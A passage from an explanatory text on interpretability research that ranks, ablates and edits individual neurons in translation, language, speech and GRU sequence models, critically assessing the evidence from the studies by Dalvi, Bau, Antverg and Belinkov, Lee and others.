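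The penalties determine how the classifier distributes weight across correlated units. In the made-up network above, the L2 penalty was lower for weights of 2 and 2 on the identical units 1 and 2 than for weights of 4 and 0, while the L1 penalty was 4 in both cases. Suppose that the activations of unit 2 are 10% larger, +1.1 or −1.1. Under L1 alone, the weights that give the same predictions with the smallest penalty are 0 on unit 1 and 3.64 on unit 2. Under L2 alone, they are 1.81 and 1.99. L1 therefore drops a unit that carries the same information as its neighbour, while L2 keeps both, including any that the network does not use.

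Dalvi and colleagues expected a translation model to contain both single specialized units and groups of correlated ones, so they used both penalties, setting $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.00001. Accuracy on English parts of speech was 93.4%, compared with 94.0% without penalties.

For a single label, the procedure ranks units by the absolute values of their classifier weights. The salient units are the top-ranked units that together make up a chosen share of the total absolute weight. If five units have weights of 0.9, −0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 2.0, so the first unit accounts for 45% and the first two for 75%. To rank units for a set of labels, the procedure starts with a small share and collects the salient units of every label. It then raises the share step by step, adding any new units to the end of the ranking.

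### From 2,000 units to 200

Dalvi and colleagues tested for part of speech in three languages, word structure (morphology) in French and German, and semantic categories in English. They also tested for the position of a word in its sentence and whether it was the name of a month. Some of the top units were easy to interpret. Unit 1902 was strongly positive on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative on past forms such as "misappropriated". Unit 1925 responded most to the names of months, although "presidential" was also among its top ten words.

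They tested the ranking on the classifier in two ways. In the masking test, they kept the trained classifier and set all activations to zero except those of the top or bottom units. In the retraining test, they trained a new classifier on the selected units alone. These are the accuracies in percent for the translation models:

| Labels | All units | Top 10%, masking | Bottom 10%, masking | Top 10%, retraining | Bottom 10%, retraining |
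|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| French part of speech | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| German part of speech | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| English semantic category | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |

A classifier retrained on the 200 top-ranked units comes within five percentage points of the accuracy achieved with all 2,000, and one retrained on the top 400 comes within two and a half. But a new classifier trained on the 200 lowest-ranked units still gets 81% of English parts of speech right, so information about part of speech must be spread over most of the encoder.

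Much of this information may be just the word's identity. A baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6% for English parts of speech, and for French morphology it beats the classifier, 89.5% to 88.0%. The encoder receives the word at the same step, just as the lookup-table encoders received the name of the table the classifier had to predict.

Word identity could also partly explain why the encoder spreads some categories over more units than others. Dalvi and colleagues counted the units that make up 25% of each label's weight and found several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives, fewer than ten for full stops and question adverbs such as "when", and only a couple for months. A few units are enough to recognize twelve month names, while nouns include thousands of different words. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied the elastic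 net to Transformers and found a similar contrast, with verbs spread over many units and interjections over fewer.

Like Hupkes's masking test, these tests changed only the classifier. Finding out whether the decoder depends on a unit requires setting that unit to zero in the translation model itself and translating the sentence again.

### Neurons that recur across models

The main ranking used for this second kind of ablation needs no labels. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) trained 18 LSTM models with attention. Fifteen translated from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, three for each language, and the other three copied English sentences. Each of the three models for a language had a different set of 500,000 training sentences.

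They reasoned that separately trained models should learn similar properties, so a unit that has a close counterpart in another model is probably important. All 18 models read English, which makes it possible to compare units word by word. The simplest score for unit $i$ of model $m$ is its best match anywhere else:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

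where $\rho$ is the correlation between the activations of two units over the same words. A stricter score, MinCorr, finds the best match in each of the other models and takes the lowest of these correlations, so a unit ranks high only if it has a counterpart in every model. A third method, LinReg, predicts the unit from all the units of another model together, which can detect information that the other model distributes. The fourth, SVCCA, ranks directions, which are weighted combinations of units.

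Bau and colleagues zeroed the chosen units in all the encoder's states after the encoder had finished and before the decoder started, so the ablation could not disturb the encoder's recurrence. They measured the damage as the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a model's translations and reference translations. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 of the encoder's 500 top-layer units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points under any of the three unit rankings, and zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. The other language pairs showed the same pattern. Removing five SVCCA directions lowered BLEU by 15 points, but each direction can involve every unit, so this doesn't mean that the information is in five units.

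Dalvi and colleagues used a similar cross-model ranking on their 2,000-unit encoders. Zeroing the top 50 units, or 2.5%, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Zeroing units in the order given by the part-of-speech or semantic classifier hurt translation less than zeroing the top cross-model units, but more than zeroing the bottom ones. The steep losses therefore came from zeroing units chosen by the label-free cross-model ranking, and are not evidence that either classifier had found the units that matter most for translation.

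Large activations alone probably don't explain these losses. Dalvi and colleagues also ranked the units of a single model by their variance and by their distance from the mean. Zeroing the top units in these rankings caused smaller losses, and fewer than 10% of the top 50 were also in the cross-model top 50.

### What a loss of BLEU shows

BLEU counts how many words and short runs of words a translation shares with the reference, without distinguishing between types of error. With the standard runs of one to four words, a 20-word translation that matches its reference except for one word in the middle scores about 86 instead of 100, whether the wrong word is a verb in the wrong tense or an unrelated noun. If ablating a group of units lowers BLEU by 15 points over a test set, those units were needed for translation, but the drop does not identify their function.

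In Bau and colleagues' English–Spanish model, position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variance of the top MaxCorr unit and 88% of the second, while the third responded to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Under MinCorr, eight of the top ten units mainly tracked position. Without position information, a decoder might skip, repeat or misorder words, which would affect every part of speech. If these units are zeroed together with 40 others, the loss of BLEU can't be divided among position, conjunctions and other functions.

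To tie a group of neurons to a sub-function, a researcher needs a measure specific to that sub-function, such as the share of verbs translated in the right tense, and has to show that other aspects of the translation survive ablation of the group. Dalvi and colleagues did not report separate measures of this kind when they zeroed units according to the part-of-speech ranking, so it is unknown whether the translation of nouns and verbs suffered more than, say, that of numbers.

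### Changing tense, number and gender

Bau and colleagues' attempts to control the output are more specific, because they predict a particular change in the translation. They first scored each encoder unit by how well its activation predicted the tense, number or gender of the Spanish word that corresponds to the English one. Then they translated a sentence again after setting the best units, at the chosen word, to

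$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is a unit's mean activation for the value they wanted to change (for example, past) and $\mu_2$ its mean for the value they wanted to obtain (present). At $\beta = -1$ the unit gets exactly $\mu_2$, and a more negative $\beta$ overshoots it. The change counted as a success if the corresponding Spanish word had the desired value. These were the best success rates:

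| Change | Units modified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Setting the tense unit almost always removed the old tense, but it didn't always produce the new one. Of 1,225 past-tense words, 820 became present and only 85 stayed past; most of the others no longer corresponded to any word with a tense. Of 3,235 present-tense words, 1,586 became past and 1,363 lost their tense. At the best success rate, translation quality fell by about 2 BLEU points.

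In one example, a small change to a unit for grammatical number turned "Las partes interesadas" (the interested parties) into "La parte interesada", changing the article and adjective along with the noun. Larger changes produced "Gran útil", which is singular but meaningless. Gender was harder to control, no doubt partly because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the model has to use a different noun. The masculine version of "partes" was "partidos", which normally means political parties.

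The output of an LSTM unit always lies between −1 and 1, but in the published tense examples Bau and colleagues set the unit to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, which the encoder could never produce. The examples show that the decoder changes tense when the unit's value is extreme enough, but not that the unit's ordinary variation determines the tense. Bau and colleagues did not report success rates for randomly chosen units set to equally extreme values. Replacing the activation with one from a real sentence in the other tense would have been a stricter test.

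The copying models provide some independent support for the tense units. For a tense unit in an English–Arabic model, the closest match in another translation model was usually also one of that model's best predictors of tense. In two of the three copying models, the closest match could not predict tense at all, which fits the idea that translating into a language with tenses leads the encoder to develop tense units. In the third, however, the closest match was the model's best tense unit.

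### A good classifier can hide a poor ranking

Researchers usually rank units with one classifier, then test the ranking by training another classifier of the same type on only the top units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), the second of whom co-authored both translation studies, object in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that the resulting accuracy depends on both the classifier and the ranking. The classifier's strength or weakness can therefore make a bad ranking look good or a good one look bad. The objection also applies to the retraining test of Dalvi and colleagues and to the selection of groups in the lookup-table models.

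To separate the two factors, they combined each ranking with different classifiers. Their models were M-BERT and XLM-R, multilingual Transformers that learn to fill in missing words and do not translate. The tests covered 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages and three layers of 768 units, which gave 156 combinations for each model. They compared three rankings:

- **Linear** is a slightly modified version of Dalvi and colleagues' ranking.
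- **Gaussian**, from earlier work by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, assumes that activations follow a normal distribution, and repeatedly adds the unit that most improves a classifier based on this assumption.
- **Probeless**, their own proposal, uses no classifier. It computes each unit's average activation for every value of the attribute and ranks the units by the differences between these averages.

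They gave the linear and Gaussian classifiers the top units from each ranking, from the same rankings reversed, and from a random ranking. In almost half of the combinations, the results were as hoped, with every ranking better than random and random better than every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own top units, and sometimes the linear classifier had this advantage over the Gaussian. For small groups of units, the linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

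The Gaussian classifier's high accuracy came partly from memorizing words. Antverg and Belinkov checked this with a control task, in which each word type gets a random label. Because the labels are random, a classifier can predict them well only by memorizing the label for each word. A classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Once the groups of neurons were large enough, the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one with every ranking.

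### Encoded and used

The other pitfall is that a ranking can favour units that contain the information but do not affect the output, as the three-unit network illustrated. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by changing the top-ranked units in M-BERT and examining the words it then predicted.

Zeroing the ranked units was uninformative. In most combinations, about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, could be zeroed without changing the output, possibly because the units are redundant. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", or meaningless punctuation when 600 to 700 units were zeroed. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked units worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

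They therefore shifted the activations instead. To change a word's attribute from value $z$ to value $z'$, they altered each selected unit $j$ by

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j \left(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\right)$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the unit's average activation for words with value $z$. The factor $\alpha_j$ is 8 for the highest-ranked unit and decreases down the ranking. The desired result is a prediction with the right word but the wrong value, such as "made" for "makes" when the attribute is tense. "Prepared" would not count. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless units produced such errors in 37% of predictions, out of a total error rate of 49%. Zeroing the same 50 units produced none, and an error rate of only 1%.

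For the final layer, the table gives the share of these specific errors at the point where shifting further units hardly increased it, with the number of units in brackets:

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking is the worst in all three rows, even though its classifier often had the highest accuracy. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the model uses the selected units. The case for Probeless is less clear, because the linear ranking did about as well in XLM-R, and Probeless also caused more unrelated errors in M-BERT.

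The shifting test may also favour Probeless, because Probeless selects the units with the largest differences between averages and the test moves each unit in proportion to that same difference. With equal numbers of units, the test usually moves the Probeless group further. Antverg and Belinkov had criticized the use of the same classifier to rank units and to evaluate the ranking, but here the same measure both ranks the units and determines how far the test moves them.

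### Rankings after the criticism

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), three of whom worked on the original ranking study, accepted in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* that classifier accuracy is a poor measure. In BERT, a Transformer for English, classifiers using 30 randomly chosen units recognized a part of speech with an average accuracy of 81%, and those using 100 random units reached 92%. With the same numbers of units, the best method scored 95% and 98%. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the improvement over guessing did not depend on which units were chosen.

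Fan and colleagues proposed judging a ranking by its agreement with other rankings, on the assumption that units selected by several methods are more informative. Among six methods, Probeless had the highest agreement score, 0.53, followed by the elastic net with 0.51, while random lists scored 0.02. The top units of Probeless and the elastic net overlapped by up to 66%, although only the elastic net needs a classifier. L2 regularization alone overlapped with other methods by at most 29%, which Fan and colleagues attribute to its tendency to select groups of correlated and redundant units.

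Measuring agreement between methods avoids evaluating a classifier's ranking with the same classifier. It does not show whether the model uses the neurons, however, because all six methods examine only the activations and the labels. In the three-unit network, all six could agree on unit 2, which the decoder does not use. The votes are also not fully independent, because three of the six methods are the same linear classifier with different penalties. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could distort the result.

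Other researchers have gone further in combining activation statistics with interventions. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026), for example, selects units by their activation on masculine, feminine and gender-neutral sentences, then masks the groups for the genders that the generated text should avoid.

### Speech models in 2025 and 2026

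Some recent work on speech models intervenes on parts larger than single units. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) replaced and ablated whole attention and feed-forward blocks in Whisper, an encoder-decoder model for speech recognition. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) changed the language of the transcript by editing a language subspace, a set of directions in the activations of Whisper's encoder.

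*Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models* (Nakai, Suresh and Demberg, 2026) is a more direct successor to the translation studies. The researchers mainly examine SeamlessM4T v2, a Transformer with separate encoders for speech and text and a shared text decoder. They ask whether the model uses the same units for a language when the input is speech as when it is text.

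The ranking scores each unit by how well its average activation alone separates one language from four others. No classifier combines the units, so a unit's score doesn't depend on which other units it correlates with. The measurement was repeated at several points in the output because the decoder relies more on its own previous words as the output gets longer. The search for units that represent the input language used translation from every language into English. The search for units that control the output language used speech recognition, where input and output are in the same language. Because both languages always change together in speech recognition, its activations cannot separate the two roles, and evidence for control has to come from an intervention.

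The controls were random units from the same parts of the network and units from the middle of the ranking. Of the top 1,000 units for a language in one medium, speech or text, 5 to 7% were also among the top units for any language in the other. Random sets shared 14 to 15%, so speech and text overlap less than expected by chance. In Qwen2-Audio, which is a decoder-only model rather than an encoder-decoder, the overlap was 45 to 47%, against 14 to 16% for random sets.

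In SeamlessM4T, the units that speech and text shared tended to belong to the same language. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, this preference was 0.46 at the first output step and about 0.2 at steps 6 and 11. However, the middle-ranked units, which should not be selective for language, scored 0.81 at the first step. They scored close to zero at steps 6 and 11, but the top units' preference at those steps was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for units that serve the same language in both speech and text is therefore weak for SeamlessM4T and much stronger for Qwen2-Audio, where the score was 1.00 at every step.

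Nakai and colleagues fixed the 1,000 highest- and 1,000 lowest-ranked control units from speech recognition at their median activations for the target language. They then counted the output tokens in the target script, Latin or East Asian. This count measures output language far more specifically than BLEU does, but it does not distinguish German from French and would include nonsense in the right script. When the model repeated written text instead of transcribing speech, fixing the same units had an effect 36% as large as in speech recognition for units found at step 6, and 49% as large for those found at step 11. Some of the control over output language therefore seems to be common to speech and text, but showing this took 2,000 units, whereas Bau and colleagues changed tense with one.

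Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*, ranked units directly by their effect on the output, so a unit could not rank highly just for encoding information the network doesn't use. Their network uses a convolutional layer and a GRU to turn recordings of brain activity into speech. One participant had spoken, mimed and imagined the same 100 sentences. For instance, while the network processed a mimed sentence, they replaced a unit's activations with those from the spoken version and measured whether the reconstructed speech improved.

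No single unit made much difference, with correlation with the true speech changing by around 0.0001 on average. Small groups of the best units helped more, but adding further units eventually made the result worse. Maghsoudi and colleagues then measured how much the best units for different sources, such as spoken and imagined speech, overlapped. In the GRU, the overlap was five to eight times that expected from random sets of the same size, while in the convolutional layer it was no higher than chance. They don't describe using separate recordings to choose the units and test the groups, so the gains from the best groups may be somewhat inflated.

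## Counting to an output position

A translation model has to stop at the right point, although its input doesn't specify how long the translation should be. Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, looked for the units that track length in an English–French LSTM model without attention, whose encoder had two layers of 1,000 units each. They recorded the values of the memory cells after every source word, then fitted a linear regression to predict the number of words read so far. With all 1,000 units, the regression explained 99% of the variance for the lower layer and 98% for the upper one. No single unit did as well, but the best one in the upper layer explained 89%.

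The activation of such a unit falls with each source word and rises with each target word, and the probability of the end-of-sentence symbol jumps at about the time the activation returns to zero. This would happen if the decoder used the unit to decide when to stop, or if the unit merely followed length information held elsewhere. Shi and colleagues did not overwrite the units to find out which. If the decoder does use the unit, setting it back by two steps during decoding should make the translation two words longer.

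Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on a different counting task in *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model*.

### Placing a given word

Lee and colleagues' model receives a line of text followed by a word and a position, and must write a next line with that word in that position. For the input "the rain fell all night", "i", "4", one correct output is "and in bed i lay awake". The training data were pairs of consecutive lines from books and song lyrics. For each pair, they picked a random word from the second line and appended the word and its position to the first line. No marker separated these instructions from the rest of the input, and the training loss gave the chosen word no extra weight.

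The model is a GRU encoder-decoder without attention, and the decoder starts from the encoder's last state. It put the word in the right position in 98.5% of cases on one dataset and 98.1% on the other. LSTMs averaged 97.5%, and models that had to place several words at once reached 95.2%.

Let $t = 0$ be the step at which the encoder reads the position, so that it reads the word at $t = -1$ and the decoder outputs its first word at $t = 1$. Let $T$ be the position where the word should appear. Because the model has no attention, the decoder receives information about the instructions only through the state $h_0$.

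The decoder might also get information about its position from the word it has just produced, which it receives as its next input. When Lee and colleagues replaced all these inputs with random words, the accuracy was still 98.0%, so the count must be in the hidden state.

### From candidates to a tested group

Lee and colleagues searched for functional groups in three stages, separately for each of the 50 most common words, with positions from 1 to 13.

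They trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, on the hidden states. If it was more than 95% accurate, they considered the hypothesis plausible and selected candidate units by recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly removes the units with the smallest classifier weights and retrains the classifier on the rest. The lookup-table study instead ranked units by the weights of a single classifier. Retraining makes the procedure less likely to discard both of two duplicate units, because when one is removed, the other can take over its weight. But the remaining unit may still be the one that the decoder doesn't use.

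**Integrated gradients remove units with little influence.** This method, from earlier work by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, assigns each unit a share of the network's output. Let $x$ be the hidden state at some step, $x'$ a baseline state, and $F(x)$ the probability that the network writes the chosen word at step $T$. The score of unit $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

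The state moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. The integral is the average slope of $F$ with respect to unit $i$ along this line, and the factor in front is the distance the unit moves. The scores of all units add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

To test the group, Lee and colleagues overwrote the remaining units with values chosen to produce a particular change in the output, and counted how often that change occurred.

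In the three-unit network described earlier, the second stage separates units 1 and 2, which the probe could not tell apart. Suppose the decoder writes 1 with probability $\sigma(4x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the activation of unit 1, and the baseline is zero. When $x_1 = 1$, unit 1's score is $\sigma(4) - \sigma(0) = 0.98 - 0.5 = 0.48$. Unit 2 has no connection to the decoder, so its score is zero. The ordinary gradient at $x_1 = 1$ would be only 0.07, because the probability is already close to its maximum. Averaging the gradient over the whole path from the baseline to $x_1 = 1$ avoids underestimating unit 1 in this way.

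The scores depend on the baseline, just as the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value, and Lee and colleagues do not specify their baseline in the paper's main text. A high score also doesn't show what a unit does. A unit that stores the word "i" and a unit that counts the steps until position 4 can both affect the probability of "i" at that position. To distinguish them, one has to change their values and see whether the output has the wrong word or the right word in the wrong place.

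The 95% threshold in the first stage is less demanding than it sounds. The 50 words make up 48% of the data, so on average each is the chosen word in about 1% of examples. The main text does not describe the class balance, and without balanced classes, a classifier that always predicted "some other word" would be right about 99% of the time. For the storing neurons, Lee and colleagues also accepted the hypothesis based on training accuracy, which a classifier can raise by memorising its examples. However, they deliberately selected candidates loosely and relied on the later stages to remove false positives.

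### Storing, counting, triggering and outputting

They found four types of neurons for each word:

| Type | How they selected it | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | Separates states for this word from states for other words | 15–25% |
| Counting | Predicts the number of steps left, $T - t$ | about 20% |
| Triggering | Separates the state at $T - 1$ from earlier states | 15–25% |
| Outputting | Contributes most to the word's score at $T$ | about 20% |

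For the instructions "i" and "4", the process runs as follows:

| Step | Network reads or writes | What changes in the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Reads "i" | The storing neurons take on values specific to "i" and then hold them |
| 0 | Reads "4" | The counting neurons jump to a starting value for position 4 |
| 1 | Writes "and" | The counting neurons move towards their end value |
| 2 | Writes "in" | The counting neurons move further |
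| 3 | Writes "bed" | The counting neurons reach their end value and the triggering neurons change sharply |
| 4 | Writes "i" | The outputting neurons change and give "i" the highest score |

Counting depends mostly on the neuron's starting value. In many counting neurons, the activation drops when the encoder reads the position, and the drop is larger for later positions. The activation then rises by a roughly constant amount at each step to the same end value, whatever the position. (Other counting neurons do the reverse, starting high and falling.) For example, if the end value is 0.5 and the activation rises by 0.1 per step, the neuron starts at 0.2 for a word at position 4, which is triggered three steps after $t = 0$. It starts at −0.7 for a word at position 13, which is triggered after twelve steps.

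A GRU unit's activation lies between −1 and 1, so a neuron that covers 13 positions in equal steps can move by at most 2/12, or about 0.17, per step. This leaves limited room for distant positions. In the translation model of Shi and colleagues, the encoder had to build up the count word by word, whereas here a single symbol sets it and only the decoder has to count.

The last step is harder to explain because the outputting neurons have to change suddenly. If they changed earlier, the network would output "i" too soon. Their new values also have to depend on the storing neurons, which have held the word's identity all along without causing the network to output it.

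Lee and colleagues explain this with the gates of the GRU. The outputting neurons can change only when their update gates are open. The reset gates of the storing neurons must also be open, or the stored word cannot influence the candidate values. They propose that the triggering neurons open both sets of gates at the same time.

To test this, Lee and colleagues masked the triggering neurons at step $T - 1$ and measured the gates one step later. They write the update gate the other way round from the equations given earlier, so the figures here are one minus theirs. For the word "i", these are the average gate values:

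| Gates | Triggering neurons present | Triggering neurons masked |
|---|---|---|
| Update gates of the outputting neurons | 0.933 | 0.590 |
| Reset gates of the storing neurons | 0.860 | 0.594 |

An outputting neuron therefore normally keeps about 7% of its old value at this step, but 41% when the triggering neurons are masked.

A gate is the logistic function of a weighted sum. A sum of zero gives 0.5, so the masked gates are close to neutral. An update gate of 0.933 corresponds to a sum of 2.63, and one of 0.590 to a sum of 0.36. By this rough calculation, which treats the averages as single gates, the triggering neurons account for 86% of the sum that opens the update gates and 79% of the sum that opens the reset gates. This supports the proposed mechanism more directly than a drop in accuracy would, because it measures the step through which the neurons are supposed to act, but the figures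 are for one word only.

### Moving the word earlier or later

The replacement tests gave these accuracies, in percent. For the counting and triggering neurons, a result is correct only if the word appears at the new position the hypothesis predicts.

| Change to the hidden state | Expected result | Lyrics | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing neurons set to zero at $T - 1$ | Word lost | 10.7 | 20.0 |
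| Storing neurons given their values from one step before | No change | 87.9 | 83.3 |
| Counting neurons set back 1 step | Word 1 step late | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Counting neurons set back 2 steps | Word 2 steps late | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Counting neurons set back 3 steps | Word 3 steps late | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Triggering values copied 1 step earlier | Word 1 step early | 99.8 | 94.2 |
| Triggering values copied 2 steps earlier | Word 2 steps early | 96.4 | 93.0 |
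| Triggering values copied 3 steps earlier | Word 3 steps early | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Triggering values copied 4 steps earlier | Word 4 steps early | 84.1 | 90.4 |

(In the first two rows, the figure is the share of words that still appeared in their original position, so a low figure in the first row is what the hypothesis predicts.)

The counting result is the strongest evidence in the study. Damage to the network could easily stop it from writing the word, but would hardly ever make it write the right word exactly three steps late. Changing about a fifth of the hidden units at once evidently did not disrupt the rest of the mechanism, because the network still stored which word to write and detected the new moment to write it.

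The delay also persists after the intervention. If the GRU kept a second, independent count that could restore the first at the next step, the word would often have appeared at its original position.

However, a group can pass this test even if many of its units do not count. If Lee and colleagues had set back the entire hidden state by three steps, the decoder would have continued from an earlier state and written the word three steps late, since its inputs hardly matter. The whole network would therefore pass. The test shows that the selected fifth of the units contains enough of the count to control the position, but not that all of those units are necessary. A random fifth would be a useful comparison, but the main text reports no random groups of equal size for any of the tests.

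The triggering test has a related problem, because the triggering and counting neurons may overlap. Lee and colleagues selected the triggering neurons by how useful they are for separating the state at $T - 1$ from earlier ones, and the counting neurons are useful for this because they reach their end value at $T - 1$. If the groups overlap, copying the "triggering" values to an earlier step also moves the counter forward, and the word would come early even if there were no separate trigger. Lee and colleagues say that the groups can overlap but do not say by how much in the main text. Repeating the test after removing all counting neurons from the triggering group would settle the question. Setting back the counting neurons and checking whether the triggering neurons change correspondingly later would test the link between the two groups.

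The triggering test also becomes less accurate with distance, falling from 99.8% to 84.1% on the lyrics. This suggests that the output depends on other parts of the state as well as the triggering neurons, and that those parts are less ready to produce the output when it is further away.

Zeroing the storing neurons shows that correct output depends on them at $T - 1$, but tells us much less about their function, because setting 15 to 25% of a recurrent state to zero could prevent correct output for many reasons. If the neurons only store the word, zeroing them should leave the timing intact, and the network should output some other word at position $T$ and then continue. Measuring accuracy only for the original word can't show whether this happened.

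A test for stored words could be as specific as the one for counting. One could run the network once with "i" as the chosen word and once with "you", then copy the values of both words' storing neurons from the "you" run into the "i" run. The network should then write "you" at the position requested for "i". Both groups would have to be copied because each word has its own, and the group for "i" may lack neurons that distinguish "you" from other words. The main text does not report such a test.

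The second row of the table is also weaker support than it appears. Lee and colleagues gave the storing neurons their values from the previous step and concluded from the high accuracy that these values stay mostly constant. But accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on the lyrics and about 15 on the books. If the values were constant, copying them would have changed nothing. Either they change enough to affect the output, or some storing neurons also count. If some also count, using their earlier values would delay the word, and the test would record an error even though the network had stored the word correctly.

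Each word has its own storing group, but the groups must overlap. There are fifty groups, and each contains about a fifth of the units, so an average unit belongs to about ten of them. A neuron that stores "i" is therefore not dedicated to that word. The network represents each word by a combination of activations, and the classifier selects the units that best distinguish that combination from the others.

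The model could use one counter for every word, or partly different counters for different words. Lee and colleagues describe the counting neurons separately for each word and don't report in the main text how much these groups overlap. Testing the counting neurons selected for "i" in a run where the model places "you" would show whether they control a common counter.

The tests of the outputting neurons gave the most extreme figures and are the least informative. The output layer computes a score for each word $A$ by multiplying every unit's activation by a fixed weight and adding the results:

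$$\text{score}(A) = \sum_i h_{T,i}\,W_{A,i}$$

Lee and colleagues selected the units with the largest terms in this sum. When they set these units to zero just before the output layer, accuracy fell to nearly 0%. When they kept only these units and zeroed the remaining 80%, accuracy was 99.9%.

The selection almost guarantees both results. If five units contribute 3, 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 to the score for "i", the total is 4. Zeroing the two largest leaves −1, while keeping only those two raises the score to 5. The scores of other words change too, so neither result is certain. The test shows that a fifth of the units can be enough to choose the word at the last step. It does not independently confirm that the network contains a special group for output, because every linear output layer has some units that contribute more than others.

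### Counts without counting neurons

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained recurrent networks on a counting task that contains no symbols for numbers. A network reads 1 to 20 object symbols and a symbol that marks the end of the list. It must then write one response symbol for each object symbol, followed by an end symbol. The researchers left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to test generalisation, and analysed the networks once their accuracy exceeded 99%.

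A simple program for this task adds one to a count for each object, subtracts one for each response, and stops at zero. If the network works this way, replacing its count with one from another sequence should change the number of responses. For example, if it has three responses left and its count is replaced with seven, it should write seven more and stop.

In an LSTM with 20 units, the activations of two units visibly followed the count. Grant and colleagues copied both activations from one sequence into another, but this was not enough to transfer the count. The network wrote the predicted number of responses in only 39.9% of cases, and its errors had no consistent pattern, such as always being one too high or one too low.

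They had much more success with a method called distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the hidden state instead of single units. It learns a rotation $Q$ of the state and exchanges some coordinates of the rotated vector:

$$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\left((I - D)\,Q h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q h_{\text{source}}\right)$$

Here $D$ has a 1 on its diagonal for each coordinate taken from the source sequence and a 0 for each of the others. The method trains $Q$ so that the exchange changes the output as the program predicts, then tests $Q$ on new examples. Copying individual units is the special case in which $Q$ leaves the state unrotated.

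In the same 20-unit LSTM, a version of this method that allows any invertible linear map, not just a rotation, transferred the count through a single direction in 82.6% of cases. A linear method could therefore find the count, but it was spread over many units. The comparison may be somewhat uneven, because for LSTMs the search covered both the hidden state and the memory cell. If the two-unit exchange changed only the hidden state, the cell could have restored the old count.

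This helps explain why Lee and colleagues needed about 20% of their units to control a position. A classifier that selects units can approximate a direction by including all the units with large components along it. Such a group can control the count reliably even if no small subset of it does. Two of 20 units may have been too few, so the failed exchange does not contradict the successful test of counting neurons in the GRU.

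The exchanged counts in Grant and colleagues' networks behaved less like whole numbers than we would expect from the program. In a GRU with 128 units, exchanges failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. Lee and colleagues moved the count by at most three steps, so their 99% result might not hold for a larger shift, such as from position 2 to position 12.

Grant and colleagues also found that a successful prediction need not identify a unique mechanism. They trained GRUs on a version of the task that used the same symbol for objects and responses. With the more flexible linear map, these GRUs matched each of two programs in more than 95% of cases. One is the program with a single count that rises and falls, and the other keeps separate counts of objects and responses and stops when they are equal. The difference between the separate counts is the single count, so a linear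 map can convert one description into the other.

### Tokens without storing neurons

Storing a sequence is harder than storing one word because each token has its own position. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied how GRUs store sequences. The networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then repeated them in order. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of sequences correctly, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and larger ones were essentially perfect.

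The researchers expected each position to have its own part of the hidden state. They tested this with a variant of distributed alignment search that assigns every rotated coordinate to at most one position. Exchanging the coordinates for the third position, say, should change the third output token and leave all others alone. They counted an exchange as correct only if the entire output matched the prediction:

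| Hidden units | Separate part for each position | Separate part for each pair of neighbours | Position stored as magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
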